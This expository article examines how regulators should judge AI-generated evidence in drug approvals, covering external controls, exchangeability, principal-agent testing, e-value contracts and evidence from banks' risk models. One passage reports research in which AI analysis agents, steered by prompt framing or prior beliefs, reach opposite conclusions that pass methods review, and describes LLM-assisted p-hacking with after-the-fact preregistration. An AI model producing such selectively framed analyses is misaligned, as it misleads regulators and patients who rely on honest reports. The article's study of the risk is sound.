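# How regulators should judge AI-generated evidence submitted by the parties they regulate

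## Randomised trials, external controls and evidence made with AI

Before a company can sell a medicine, it must convince a regulator that the medicine works and that its benefits outweigh its harms. In the United States that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA); in the European Union the European Medicines Agency (EMA) carries out the assessment. The sponsor, the company that needs the approval, normally designs the trial, pays for it, analyses the data and writes the report. Sponsors now also submit AI-generated evidence, meaning data, comparison groups, analyses or documents that an AI system produced in whole or in part.

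Often the regulator has little else to check this material against. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to new drugs the FDA approved from 2016 through 2024. From 2017, the most common number of studies behind an approval was one, and industry sponsored a growing share of the studies. An FDA associate commissioner, Abdoo (2026), in *Remarks for Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS) Annual Meeting Plenary*, described a policy shift from two main trials per drug to one trial plus confirmatory evidence, which leaves no second trial to expose a misleading result.

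### What randomisation does

The effect of a drug is the difference between what happened to the patients who took it and what would have happened to them without it. Nobody observes the second outcome. A randomised trial uses a control group as a substitute, with chance deciding which patients get the drug. The two groups then differ at the start only by luck, even in characteristics that nobody recorded. *Externally Controlled Trials* (Zhu, Izem and colleagues, 2026), a review by university, company and FDA statisticians, adds that analysing a randomised trial takes very little statistical modelling.

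The groups can still differ by luck, but the likely size of such differences can be calculated. The p-value is the probability, if the drug does nothing, of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, a result is statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A useless drug will pass that test one time in twenty. These results are false positives, and in half of them (one trial in forty) the drug will look helpful rather than harmful. The p-value is not the probability that the drug is useless, though people often read it that way. It also accounts only for chance, because the calculation assumes that nothing else separates the groups.

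It also assumes that the sponsor ran only one analysis. If a sponsor tests a useless drug in twenty independent ways and reports the best result, the chance that this result significantly favours the drug is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Analyses of a single dataset overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but an outsider cannot work out how much lower without knowing how many analyses the sponsor tried. The remedy is prespecification, which means fixing the data sources, outcomes and analyses in writing before anyone has seen the results.

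Many trials use a surrogate endpoint, which is a measurement such as tumour shrinkage or the level of a protein that stands in for the benefit patients care about, such as a longer life. In the US, accelerated approval allows a treatment onto the market on the basis of a surrogate or other early endpoint, on condition that a later trial confirms the benefit. Regular approvals can also rely on surrogates. According to *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, a news report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, most adult cancer approvals of the past two decades were regular approvals for expanded uses, based on surrogate endpoints.

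### Trials without a control group

In a single-arm trial every participant receives the treatment. Researchers run such trials mostly for ethical or practical reasons, and Burger, Gerlinger and colleagues (2021) give examples in *The use of external controls*. Patients with end-stage cancer and no remaining options feel that being in a control group means getting no treatment. Some diseases, such as breast cancer in men, are too rare to fill two groups. Parents of a child with a fatal illness may refuse to have the child's treatment decided at random. In slowly progressing diseases, participants will accept randomisation for a year or two, then ask for the drug just as the long-term outcome begins to show.

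Sometimes a missing control group matters little. Babies with type 1 spinal muscular atrophy usually die before the age of two and never sit unaided, so even one treated baby who sits for five seconds is informative. About 80% of women who use no contraception become pregnant within a year, so a trial of a pill with a pregnancy rate below 1% needs no control group to show that the pill works. In late-stage cancer, sponsors often set a minimum response rate in advance, commonly 20%, reasoning that tumours hardly ever shrink without treatment.

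The sponsor of a single-arm trial needs an external control, meaning a comparison group drawn from outside the trial, when the effect is moderate or untreated patients vary a lot. The control may come from earlier trials, disease registries or real-world data, which is the FDA's term for information collected routinely in health care, such as medical records and insurance claims. The FDA approved the fish-oil product Omegaven on the basis of two single-arm trials matched to a historical control group from hospital records. Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2026), in *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML*, cite a review of selected disease areas that found 45 FDA approvals relying on external controls between 2000 and 2019, 80% of them for rare diseases.

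Saving money is a weaker reason than it looks. Burger and colleagues point out that halving the number of participants does not halve the time or the cost, since planning and analysis take as long as before or longer. The ethical argument has force but is still disputed. When the FDA asked for comments on statistics in rare-disease trials, most commenters supported flexibility and a few wanted the agency to rethink its focus on randomisation, according to RAPS's *Docket commenters call for flexibility in rare disease trial design and evidence*. Future patients also have a stake, because they would take any drug approved on the basis of a misleading comparison.

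As a compromise, a hybrid trial keeps a randomised control group and adds external controls to it, so that fewer participants go without the drug. The regulator can also check whether outcomes in the external controls match those in the randomised ones. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which researchers added patients from insurance-claims data to DEVOTE, a trial of two insulins in 7,637 people with type 2 diabetes. Simply pooling everyone reversed the direction of the trial's own estimate at two years, which suggested bias in the claims data. A single-arm trial has no randomised controls with which to make this check. Hybrid designs usually include a rule for relying less on the external patients the more they differ from the randomised ones, but Burger and colleagues warn that some bias still gets through.

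### Exchangeability, with numbers

An external control can stand in for the missing group only under an assumption called exchangeability: given the recorded characteristics, the two groups would have had the same outcomes without the treatment. Write Y₀ for a patient's outcome without the drug, X for the characteristics on record, and E for an average. Then for every value x that occurs among the trial's patients,

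E(Y₀ | X = x, trial) = E(Y₀ | X = x, external).

Anyone with the data can calculate the right-hand side, because the external patients did go without the drug. The left-hand side is out of reach, because everyone in the trial took it. No quantity of data from a single-arm trial with external controls can therefore confirm the equation. If it does hold, the rest is arithmetic: find the external patients' average outcome at each x, average those figures over the trial's own mix of patients, and subtract the result from the average outcome in the trial. (The external group must also contain some patients of every type that the trial treated.)

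Suppose a drug does nothing, and 60% of patients with mild disease get better on their own, as do 20% of those with severe disease. The sponsor treats 70 patients with mild disease and 30 with severe disease, while the external controls happen to be 30 mild and 70 severe cases.

| Group | Mild | Severe | Total responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated with the useless drug | 42 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 48 of 100 |
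| External controls | 18 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 32 of 100 |
| External controls, reweighted | 42 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 48 of 100 |

The drug appears to add 16 percentage points, and a standard test on 48 against 32 gives a "significant" p-value of about 0.02. The useless drug would pass this test in nearly two out of three such trials, compared with one in forty if the trials were randomised. Enrolling more patients makes the problem worse, because with a thousand in each group the same 16 points would look beyond doubt.

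Reweighting the controls to match the treated group's mix corrects this. Each mild control counts as 70/30, or 2.33 patients, and each severe control as 30/70, or 0.43. Then 48 of the 100 weighted controls respond, and the difference disappears. But the analyst can do this only if somebody recorded severity. Otherwise the analyst has only the table's last column, which gives no sign of the problem.

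Statisticians call a difference between the groups in recorded characteristics covariate shift, and weighting or matching can remove it. They call any difference in outcomes that remains between patients with the same recorded characteristics outcome drift. As Yang and colleagues stress, researchers cannot detect outcome drift from a single-arm trial, even with a larger sample or a better algorithm.

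Severity is only one way for exchangeability to fail. The main sources of bias in external controls are these:

- Selection. Sponsors favour large academic hospitals, and investigators hesitate to enrol frail patients. People in trials frequently do better than people outside them.
- Changes in care over time. Controls from ten years ago had the medicine of ten years ago, which usually flatters the new drug.
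- Unequal measurement. Trial staff scan tumours on a schedule, while ordinary clinics scan when a doctor sees a reason to. Fewer scans mean later discovery of growth, and this can flatter the controls.
- Missing follow-up. Patients move or change insurer, and their later illnesses and deaths may never reach the database. The direction of the error depends on who leaves.
- Lack of blinding. An assessor who knows that a patient is on the new drug may judge the outcome more kindly. Pain scores are more exposed to this than deaths.

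Health records also lack an obvious first day of follow-up, which can lead to immortal time bias, an error in counting survival time. Because these biases can pull in opposite directions, a regulator cannot correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount from every externally controlled result. Burger and colleagues say the size of the increase in false positives is unknown. They add that externally controlled designs offer more options to "game the system" than a randomised trial does, since the sponsor picks the comparison group as well as the analysis, and may know beforehand how those patients fared.

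### Four kinds of AI-generated evidence

Parties can use AI in at least four places in a submission, and the errors differ enough between them that a regulator who treats every use alike will check for the wrong ones.

Much of the information a comparison needs is in free text, such as a doctor's note about how sick a patient was or a radiologist's description of a scan. Language models can extract variables from that text, which can be useful because it may supply the missing data on severity. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026) tabulates studies in which insurance codes alone showed social and behavioural problems in 0.03% to 8.3% of patients. Adding the notes raised the range to between 1.40% and 36.3%.

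An extracted variable is still an estimate, and small errors in it can change the result substantially. In the example of the useless drug, suppose the trial's doctors graded severity correctly, but the model that read the external patients' notes mislabelled one patient in ten, in both directions. Reweighting on those labels would bring the controls to 42.8% instead of 48%, so about five of the 16 false points would remain. With one label in five wrong, nine would remain. Accuracy also varies by item, which an overall figure hides. One system in Baser's table scored 0.89 out of 1 on a cancer's T stage, roughly the size of the primary tumour, but 0.24 on its M stage, which records whether the cancer has spread. Another system classified 98.2% of sentences correctly, yet its median time to progression or death was 20 months, while human readers of the records got 25.

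Some extraction errors involve timing. A model that reads a patient's whole chart can infer "severe" from what happened after treatment began, so the variable used for adjustment partly reflects the outcome. Zhu and colleagues therefore exclude this later information from the adjustment. Statistical methods can carry the uncertainty of a machine-made variable into the final result, but *Information Set Emulation* (2026) notes that they start after an analyst has accepted the variable for its role in the analysis. They don't settle whether it is suitable for that role. A review, *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, recommends that sponsors settle part of that question in advance by stating whether the algorithm scores outcomes on its own or only helps human assessors.

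With predicted or synthetic patients, by contrast, a model trained on past patients produces outcomes that no one ever had. These can be a forecast for a particular trial participant, often called a digital twin, or a whole invented control group. Yang and colleagues class a generated control group as another form of external control, which inherits the exchangeability problem from its training data. In the running example, a good generator trained on the 100 external controls without their severity will produce synthetic patients who respond 32% of the time. It will pass any test of resemblance to real patients, but the 16 false points will remain. The sponsor can also generate as many patients as it likes. A thousand synthetic controls contain no more information than the hundred real ones behind them, but a naive calculation will give a much narrower margin of error.

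AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a task in many steps with little supervision, can also run analyses. *TrialCalibre* (2025) describes one, TrialGenie, that reads a trial protocol, assembles the patient group and runs the statistics. The difficulty is that many different analyses are defensible and their results disagree. In one preprint in Baser's table, an attempt to reproduce the heart-failure trial PARADIGM-HF from existing patient data gave a hazard ratio (the rate of bad events on one drug divided by the rate on the other) of 0.93, a small benefit, with a simple model for adjusting the groups. A machine-learning model that was much better at predicting who got which drug gave 0.61, a large benefit, but this was further from the 0.81 listed for the randomised trial.

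Human teams disagree in the same way, but they are slow and expensive. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) argues that selective reporting becomes easy once defensible analyses take little time or money to produce.

The agents in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* each received a dataset, a hypothesis and a fixed definition of the quantity to estimate, and the researchers varied only the underlying model and the framing of the prompt. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) went further by giving agents opposing prior beliefs. Across four fields, including public health, the agents reported different and often opposite conclusions from the same data, and many of their reports passed a review of their methods. That last finding should worry regulators most, because a finished report is what they usually get. Prespecification also helps less than it used to. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking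 by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) explains that a researcher who already has the data and the model can run the analysis privately and register the plan afterwards.

AI-drafted documents seem to be the least of these problems. The typical errors are invented references, misquoted numbers and omissions, and a reviewer who has the underlying tables can catch most of them. A subtler risk is that a fluent rationale can make a late choice look like an early one. Companies report that AI drafting saves a lot of time, for instance cutting a fully reviewed first draft of a trial report from 180 hours to 80. But Baser notes that every such figure came from the company that used or sold the tool, and from a comparison with no concurrent control.

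Real submissions combine all of these, so the division needs to be tested on a mixed case. Suppose the sponsor of the useless drug has a hospital database that records severity only in the notes. A language model labels the controls by severity and gets one label in ten wrong. It labels few of them mild, so a generative model trained on the labelled records produces more mild controls. An agent chooses the weighting method, and another model writes the report. Seven of the 34 controls labelled mild are actually severe, so the group's response rate is 52% instead of 60%. The generative model learns the 52% rate and reproduces it in however many synthetic patients it generates. The drug then appears to have a benefit of about five percentage points, and the report truthfully states that the analysis adjusted for severity.

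Someone has to read a sample of the notes, because comparing the synthetic patients with the training records, rerunning the agent's code or checking the text against the tables would reveal nothing. The division is therefore useful when a regulator applies it to individual steps, but useless as a label for a whole submission.

The line between extraction and prediction can blur, as when a note doesn't record how well a patient copes with daily life and a model fills in the value from other entries. A workable rule is to ask whether a person could look up the right answer in the record. If not, the value is a prediction, whatever the sponsor calls it. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 1* (Baser 2026), a review of AI in health economics, describes a pattern that fits this rule. Measured gains cluster in tasks with an answer that someone can check, and they disappear where the quantity of interest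 is what would have happened otherwise.

### How common such evidence is

Real-world data are still unusual in submissions to the FDA, but their use is rising. The agency's drug centre received 10 study protocols using such data in fiscal year 2023, 11 in 2024 and 31 in 2025, according to Walker's *FDA releases latest figures on real-world evidence use in regulatory submissions*. Five of the 2025 protocols were for externally controlled trials, compared with none in the previous two years. The centre also acted on ten marketing applications containing real-world evidence in 2025. It approved five. The evidence contributed to four of those approvals, and the FDA did not rely on it for the fifth. The centre declined to approve four other applications as they stood and refused to accept one for review.

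These counts are narrow because FDA's *Real-World Evidence Submissions to the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research* covers only submissions that meet set reporting criteria. Broader searches find more real-world evidence. Yang and colleagues cite studies that found it in about a quarter of FDA approvals for expanded uses from 2022 to 2024 and in roughly one in ten EMA approval reports from 2020 to 2023.

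The numbers for AI are larger and harder to interpret. *FDA sees rapid uptick in drug and biologic submissions with AI/ML components* (Eglovitch, 2023) reports an FDA official's count of three submissions with AI components in 2018 and 170 in 2022. By October 2025 the drug centre's total since 2016 had passed 1,000, with 248 requests to begin or continue human testing in 2024; *FDA officials* (Eglovitch, 2025) lists patient selection, outcome prediction, dose modelling and safety monitoring among the uses. Seven months later Abdoo also gave a total of "over 1000", but for the drug and biologics centres combined, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

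The early counts do not measure reliance on AI either. They came from searches of the FDA's databases for "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence", according to IntuitionLabs' *How Many FDA Submissions Use AI?* (2026), a software vendor's analysis. Such a search includes submissions that mention AI only in passing and misses those that use it without mentioning it. Of the 132 submissions found for 2021, 128 were requests to test a drug in people and two were applications to market one. Those proportions are five years old and may no longer hold. FDA officials have since reported a growing number of submissions that combine AI with real-world evidence, according to RAPS's *DIA*, a conference report.

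Undisclosed use of AI could be considerable. Health technology assessment bodies, which advise on whether a health system should pay for a drug, receive much the same evidence as regulators. An audit that Baser cites found that three of 1,391 of their documents from 2023 to 2025 disclosed any use of AI, while surveys put use at between 25% and 81%. The surveys and the audit cover different people and tasks, so the gap does not directly measure concealment. Part of it may come from the disclosure forms, which cover whether AI wrote the text. Baser would have them cover the analysis instead, including whether AI chose which evidence went in, decided who counted as a patient, produced the endpoint or wrote the code, and whether the advice would be different without AI's part. Baser also searched the policy record through September 2026 and found no regulator or assessment body that had accepted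 or rejected an AI-derived endpoint as such.

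## How the submitter's interest changes what evidence is worth

A university group with nothing to sell could make every error described so far. A sponsor differs because it decides which drugs to test and what to submit, and it earns money if the regulator approves a drug. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here, the regulator) must make a decision using information from an agent (the sponsor) who has a stake in the answer.

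### Why the same p-value can be worth less

The argument has three premises. The sponsor knows more about the drug than the regulator does, because it has seen the laboratory work and the early trials. It chooses what to submit, including whether to run a trial at all. And it profits from approval even if the drug does not work. The argument needs all three, because the sponsor would not know how to slant its submission without inside knowledge, could not do so by choosing what to test if the regulator made that choice, and would have no reason to if it earned the same whether or not the drug was approved.

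A p-value is the probability that a useless drug would do at least as well in the trial as the tested drug did. The chance that a drug with a low p-value works also depends on what share of the drugs companies put through trials are useless. Suppose a test passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If half the drugs entering trials work, 94% of those that pass will work, but if only one in 21 works, 44% of those that pass will, even though the test is the same.

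A sponsor's self-interest can make a trial result weaker or stronger evidence, depending on what the trial costs and how much the sponsor stands to gain from approval. If the gain is large enough, a sponsor might test a drug that had already failed in the laboratory, which a disinterested researcher with the same knowledge would not pay to do. But the gain has to cover the cost of the trial, so a sponsor's willingness to pay for one can also be a sign that the drug is promising.

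### Honest error, selective choice and fraud

Evidence can favour the sponsor even when nobody lies. An honest error is one made without regard to which answer it favours, such as a language model mislabelling one patient in ten. Over many submissions, honest errors should hurt sponsors about as often as they help. In practice, the errors that remain may still favour the sponsor, because people search harder for mistakes when they dislike a result.

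Selective choice means picking among defensible options with the desired answer in mind. The sponsor might choose the registry whose patients did worst, or run the trial only for the drug with the largest market. Every record is genuine and every step has a rationale. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, stress that the behaviour they model is not inherently malicious, since companies are responding sensibly to costs and revenues.

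Fraud means altering or inventing records. It carries heavy legal and reputational risks, and the models in this section leave it out. An audit that proves every number genuine would therefore rule out fraud but would not solve the problem described here.

### A $10 million trial

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the argument with a numerical example. A company can pay $10 million for a trial that gives an ineffective drug a 5% chance of approval and an effective drug an 80% chance (the trial's power). The company knows whether its drug works, but the regulator does not.

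If approval brings in $100 million, a company with a useless drug would spend $10 million and expect to collect 5% of $100 million, or $5 million, so it stays out. Only effective drugs enter, and every approved drug works. If the trial and the statistics stay the same but approval brings in $1 billion, the same company expects to collect $50 million and come out $40 million ahead, so it enters. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, the regulator approves on average one useless drug (5% of 20) for every 0.8 effective ones, so 56% of the approved drugs are useless.

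Write C for the cost of the evidence, R for the profit from approval and α for the chance that a useless drug gets through. The sponsor of a useless drug expects to gain αR − C, so it has no reason to enter as long as

αR ≤ C, or equivalently α ≤ C/R.

Under the deterrence condition, a $10 million trial for a $1 billion market allows a false-positive rate of at most 1%. When Bates and colleagues tighten the test from 5% to 0.5%, the submitter's expected $40 million gain from testing an ineffective product becomes a $5 million loss.

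Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, had already shown that a regulator can deter every company whose application it does not want by committing in advance to a test at the level C/R. Tetenov estimated that level at about 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large, late-stage kind that usually decides approval. By that estimate, the usual 5% threshold is stricter than deterrence requires.

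Bates and colleagues are less reassured, because a company that was bluffing would choose a smaller, cheaper trial than average, for a drug with an unusually large market. They assume that all late-stage trials together cost $50 million and examine three simplified versions of FDA practice.

| What the regulator requires | Chance that a useless drug passes | Expected gain if approval is worth $1bn | $10bn | $100bn |
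|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two significant trials | 0.0625% | −$49m | −$44m | +$13m |
| One trial at a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45m | $0 | +$450m |
| Either of two trials significant | 4.94% | −$1m | +$444m | +$4.9bn |

Requiring two significant trials deters a bluff until the profit reaches $80 billion, which very few drugs earn. The loosest rule stops deterring bluffs at about $1 billion. That rule is looser than the FDA's normal practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one significant trial and one non-significant one.

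The FDA's shift from two main trials to one could make it much more attractive for a company to test a drug it knows is useless. Such a drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a single trial at the conventional threshold. If dropping the second trial also halves the cost to $25 million, the company can expect to gain from the attempt once the profit from approval exceeds $1 billion, compared with $80 billion before. The confirmatory evidence that accompanies the single trial would have to restore the lost deterrent.

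The relevant α is the actual chance that a useless drug passes, which can be far above the nominal rate. In the earlier example, where the sponsor treated mostly mild cases and compared them with mostly severe ones, a useless drug passed nearly two times in three. A sponsor who could foresee that imbalance would find a $10 million trial worthwhile for any profit above about $15 million. If the sponsor instead tried twenty independent analyses, with a 40% chance that at least one succeeded, the trial would be worthwhile for any profit above $25 million. A biased comparison can therefore weaken deterrence far more than raising the threshold from 1% to 5% would.

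### When AI makes evidence cheaper

Bates and colleagues' condition applies to any evidence that costs money to produce, although they do not discuss AI. Suppose AI cuts the cost of the evidence from $10 million to $1 million while approval still brings in $1 billion. The tolerable false-positive rate then falls from 1% to 0.1%. If the regulator keeps testing at the 1% level, the sponsor of a useless drug, who previously could expect only to break even, can now expect a profit of $9 million.

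A regulator that tightened the test to match would reject good drugs unless it also asked for more data. If the trial's results follow the usual bell curve, a trial that gives an effective drug an 80% chance of passing at the 5% level gives it a 56% chance at the 1% level and only 27% at the 0.1% level. Restoring the 80% chance at the 0.1% level takes about two and a half times as many patients. If each patient's data now costs a tenth of what it used to, the sponsor would still save three-quarters of what it originally spent.

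AI is likely to save the most money on assembling external controls, generating synthetic patients and running analyses. A randomised trial remains expensive because somebody still has to recruit patients, treat them and follow them for a year.

*A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, by Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, reaches a compatible result about when researchers who test many hypotheses should have to meet a stricter standard for each. If research costs rise in proportion to the number of hypotheses, no correction is necessary, because the researcher already pays for each test. If the costs are the same however many hypotheses the researcher tests, a full correction is appropriate. An AI agent that can run a hundred analyses for little more than the cost of one moves a sponsor towards the second case.

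Cheaper evidence also has a benefit that the deterrence condition leaves out. If a trial costs $10 million and has 80% power, an effective drug must be worth at least $12.5 million to justify testing it. If the trial costs $1 million, the drug needs to be worth only $1.25 million, which could make it worthwhile to test treatments for very rare diseases. The regulator would not need an extreme threshold in such small markets either. If the evidence costs $1 million and the market is worth $20 million, the tolerable false-positive rate is still 5%.

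### Evidence as a bet

A regulator has to know how much the sponsor stands to earn to use the deterrence condition directly. Bates and colleagues propose a "statistical contract" that doesn't require the regulator to know this. Before the trial, the sponsor and the regulator agree on a formula that converts the result into a licence, meaning a cap on the profit the sponsor may make from the drug. The sponsor then pays for the trial. The contract is incentive-aligned if the average licence for a useless drug is no larger than the cost of the trial.

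The formulas that meet this requirement are exactly the e-values multiplied by the trial's cost. An e-value is a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the product does not work. Ramdas and Wang (2025) explain in their textbook, *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, that larger e-values are stronger evidence of an effect, the reverse of p-values. A regulator that accepts only e-values of 20 or more will approve at most 5% of useless products, because if more than 5% of their e-values reached 20, the average would exceed 1.

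The e-value can be read as the payoff of a fair bet. A gambler who stakes $1 on a fair game gets $1 back on average, and a sponsor who stakes $10 million on a useless drug gets back a licence worth at most $10 million on average. For example, if half of all patients recover without treatment, the e-value can start at 1 and be multiplied by 1.5 for each treated patient who recovers and by 0.5 for each who does not. If the drug is useless, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the e-value averages 1 however many patients take part.

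If 15 of 20 patients recover, the e-value is about 13.7, and a $10 million trial earns a licence to make up to $137 million. If 30 of 40 recover, the e-value is about 187 and the cap is nearly $1.9 billion. If only 10 of the first 20 recover, the cap is about $560,000. Because the e-value of an effective drug grows exponentially with the number of patients, Bates and colleagues argue that the cap need not limit profits from drugs that work.

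The regulator can offer every formula of this kind and let the sponsor choose. A sponsor that wants the highest expected profit will pick an all-or-nothing formula, which is equivalent to an ordinary significance test at the level C/R. This is the deterrence condition's threshold, and the regulator reaches it without having to estimate the market.

Bates and colleagues also prove that incentive-aligned contracts, and no others, give the best worst-case outcome to a regulator that does not know how many useless drugs companies might submit. If companies can expect any profit from useless drugs, they could submit enough of them for the harm to outweigh the benefit from the good ones. When a contract removes that expected profit, the worst possible outcome is that nobody applies.

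E-values also suit evidence that arrives in stages. A conventional p-value loses its guarantee if the sponsor keeps checking and stops when the result looks good. Ramdas and Wang explain that e-values from successive studies can be multiplied, even when someone ran the second study only because the first looked promising. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) uses this property to write contracts for sponsors who can stop whenever they like.

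In one version, the regulator grants a reward r when the running e-value first reaches a level a. A useless drug has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching a, so it earns at most r/a on average from that reward. The regulator sets the rewards so that these r/a amounts add up to no more than the entry cost C. If C is $10 million, the regulator could allow $100 million of profit when the e-value reaches 20 and another $1 billion when it reaches 200, since each reward adds $5 million to the total. This scheme would suit accelerated approval, where the company sells the drug while still collecting evidence.

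The FDA does not regulate prices or profits, so it could not issue such a licence today. It does decide which patients a company may market a drug for, and Chugg and colleagues suggest that the reward could also be a broader authorisation.

A more serious limitation for external controls is that the guarantee depends on knowing how the trial's patients would fare untreated. E-values don't correct for differences in prognosis between those patients and the controls. Suppose that 60% of the trial's patients would have recovered anyway, because they were less sick than the patients behind the 50% figure. The average multiplier is then 1.1 instead of 1, and after 40 patients a useless drug has an average e-value of about 45.

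### What the models leave out

Bates and colleagues concede that sponsors seldom know their drug is useless. But they reply that companies have a seemingly endless supply of abandoned drug candidates, which would be worth reviving if the standard were loose enough. An earlier analysis they discuss recommended thresholds from 1% to 30%, depending on the disease, but did not account for the worse drugs that looser thresholds would attract.

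The regulator's position is harder when companies are unsure whether their own drugs work. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, model companies that can only estimate the probability that their drug is useless. A company that pays for a trial reveals an upper limit on that estimate. In the $100 million example the limit is high, since a company that puts the probability at 93% still breaks even. If every applicant were that doubtful, and right to be, 47% of approved drugs would be useless. Yet the deterrence condition is comfortably met in this example. It keeps out companies that are certain of failure but lets in those that are nearly certain, so a regulator should treat it as a minimum.

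Getting a drug approved on marginal evidence can also hurt the company. Insurers may refuse to pay much for the drug, patients may sue, and the regulator may trust the company less next time. Shi and colleagues treat the fear of such losses as a form of risk aversion, and a risk-averse company needs better odds before it pays for a trial. But these penalties depend on somebody discovering that the drug doesn't work, which could take years if the disease progresses slowly and the drug was approved on a single-arm trial.

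The objection that stricter tests keep out good products is harder to answer. Hossain and colleagues account for it in their model, where the regulator also counts it as an error when an effective drug fails the test or never enters it. Low-cost drugs and drugs for rare diseases are the most likely to be kept out, because their revenue may not cover the cost of a demanding trial. When they applied the model to public data on three categories of drug, the customary 0.05 threshold fitted the median revenues well. This result is reassuring about typical drugs, but the bluffs in the table above pay off only for unusually profitable ones.

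Those profitable drugs may also be the ones that would help the most patients, so wrongly rejecting one would be especially harmful. The deterrence condition limits how loose a test can safely be, but it doesn't account for this harm. More data can ease the conflict between deterring bad submissions and avoiding wrongful rejections. A minimum trial size can also help, because in Hossain and colleagues' model, a sponsor whose product is worse than the existing treatment does best with the smallest trial the rules allow.

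Regulators could also subsidise trials of promising drugs, as in a model that Chugg and colleagues cite. But under the deterrence condition, a subsidy calls for a stricter test, because the sponsor has less of its own money at risk.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

All these models assume that companies respond to incentives when they produce evidence. Banking offers an unusually direct test of that assumption. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers default. Banks have reason to keep the requirement low. Under the Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, a bank could use its own models to estimate each borrower's probability of defaulting within a year, and a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement. The bank was in much the same position as a drug sponsor, although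 a supervisor had to approve each model before the bank could use it for this purpose.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the change using loan records from the German central bank. Of 1,603 banks, 45 adopted the new approach, switching one loan portfolio at a time over several years as supervisors approved the models. During those years, these banks estimated default probabilities for all their portfolios, but only some of the estimates affected their capital. The researchers could therefore look for firms that had borrowed from two banks, one whose estimate affected its capital and one whose estimate did not. Both banks were estimating the same quantity, because a firm's probability of default does not depend on the terms of the loan.

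For the same firm in the same year, default estimates that counted toward capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. At the median, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. The borrowers were no safer where the estimates counted. Those estimates averaged 1.8%, below the actual default rates of 2.1% to 3.0% a year. The estimates that did not count averaged 2.6%, at the top of the 1.9% to 2.6% range of actual default rates for those loans.

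Behn and colleagues calculated that using the actual default rates would have raised the banks' capital requirement by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests they knew about the risk. The interest rates are weaker evidence than the defaults because the researchers had to reconstruct them from repayments and company accounts for a small part of the sample.

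The errors were largest where the banks had most to gain. Under the capital formula, slightly lowering the estimated default probability of a very safe borrower reduced required capital far more than doing the same for a risky one. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. In the quarter with the highest estimates, actual defaults were only 1.2 times the reported figure. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower estimates for the same firm than banks with plenty, and honest errors would not match the banks' financial interests in these ways.

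Yet Behn and colleagues say their findings are not about outright fraud. When a portfolio moved to the new system, banks did not lower their estimates for existing loans. Supervisors would probably have noticed if they had. The bias appeared in estimates for new loans. For loans made in the year after the reform, banks underestimated the 2009 default rate by about 0.8 percentage points more than for loans made in the year before it.

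Loan officers may have stopped entering unfavourable impressions of a firm into the model. Optimistic estimates could also accumulate on banks' books without anyone intending it, because the bank whose model is most optimistic about a firm may offer the best terms and win its business. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they think the higher interest rates count against it being the whole explanation.

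The models whose estimates counted were also slightly better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not, but a model can rank cases well and still underestimate the risk in all of them. A regulator that checks only how well a model separates sick patients from healthier ones could miss the same fault.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found that American banks with less capital reported less risk on the same loans. Several banks often share one large loan, and regulators collect each bank's estimate of the borrower's default probability. The study compared the estimates of 15 banks on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013, measuring each against the median for the same loan. Banks' average deviations ranged from 25% below the median to 69% above it. Across whole portfolios, the gap in estimated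 default probability between banks with low and high capital reached one percentage point, enough to change the capital required for a typical loan by as much as a third.

Comparing banks' estimates cannot show whose is right, and banks with little capital might simply be bolder or less competent. Plosser and Santos argue that incompetence would produce errors in both directions. A lasting taste for risk would not explain why the same bank reported lower estimates when its own capital was lower. The pattern was even stronger among the banks that led the lending group, which had other reasons to take part. This counts against the explanation that banks join only the loans they feel optimistic about. The pattern was also stronger for privately held borrowers, where outsiders have less information to check an estimate against.

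The two studies differ over where the problem is worst. Behn and colleagues found the greatest understatement for the safest borrowers, while Plosser and Santos found the strongest link with capital for risky ones. Both teams explain their result by the shape of the capital formula. The studies measured different things, so their results do not strictly conflict, but an explanation that fits both gets little support from either. The comparisons of different estimates for the same borrower are much more convincing.

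Drug regulators have a harder task than bank supervisors in one respect, because a supervisor can see within a year whether a borrower defaulted, but nobody ever sees how the patients in a single-arm trial would have fared without the drug. Although supervisors could see defaults, the understatement in Germany persisted in every year of the data, from 2008 to 2012. Behn and colleagues point out that supervisors did not see the interest rates and examined one model at a time, which left them too few defaults to establish a bias.

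A drug regulator that reviews one application at a time has the same difficulty. It could borrow Plosser and Santos's method and compare different sponsors' figures for the same quantity, such as the survival of untreated patients with a given cancer at a given stage. If the sponsors with the most at stake consistently reported the shortest survival, the regulator would have reason to examine how they chose those patients.

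## Target trial emulation as a standard for judging comparisons

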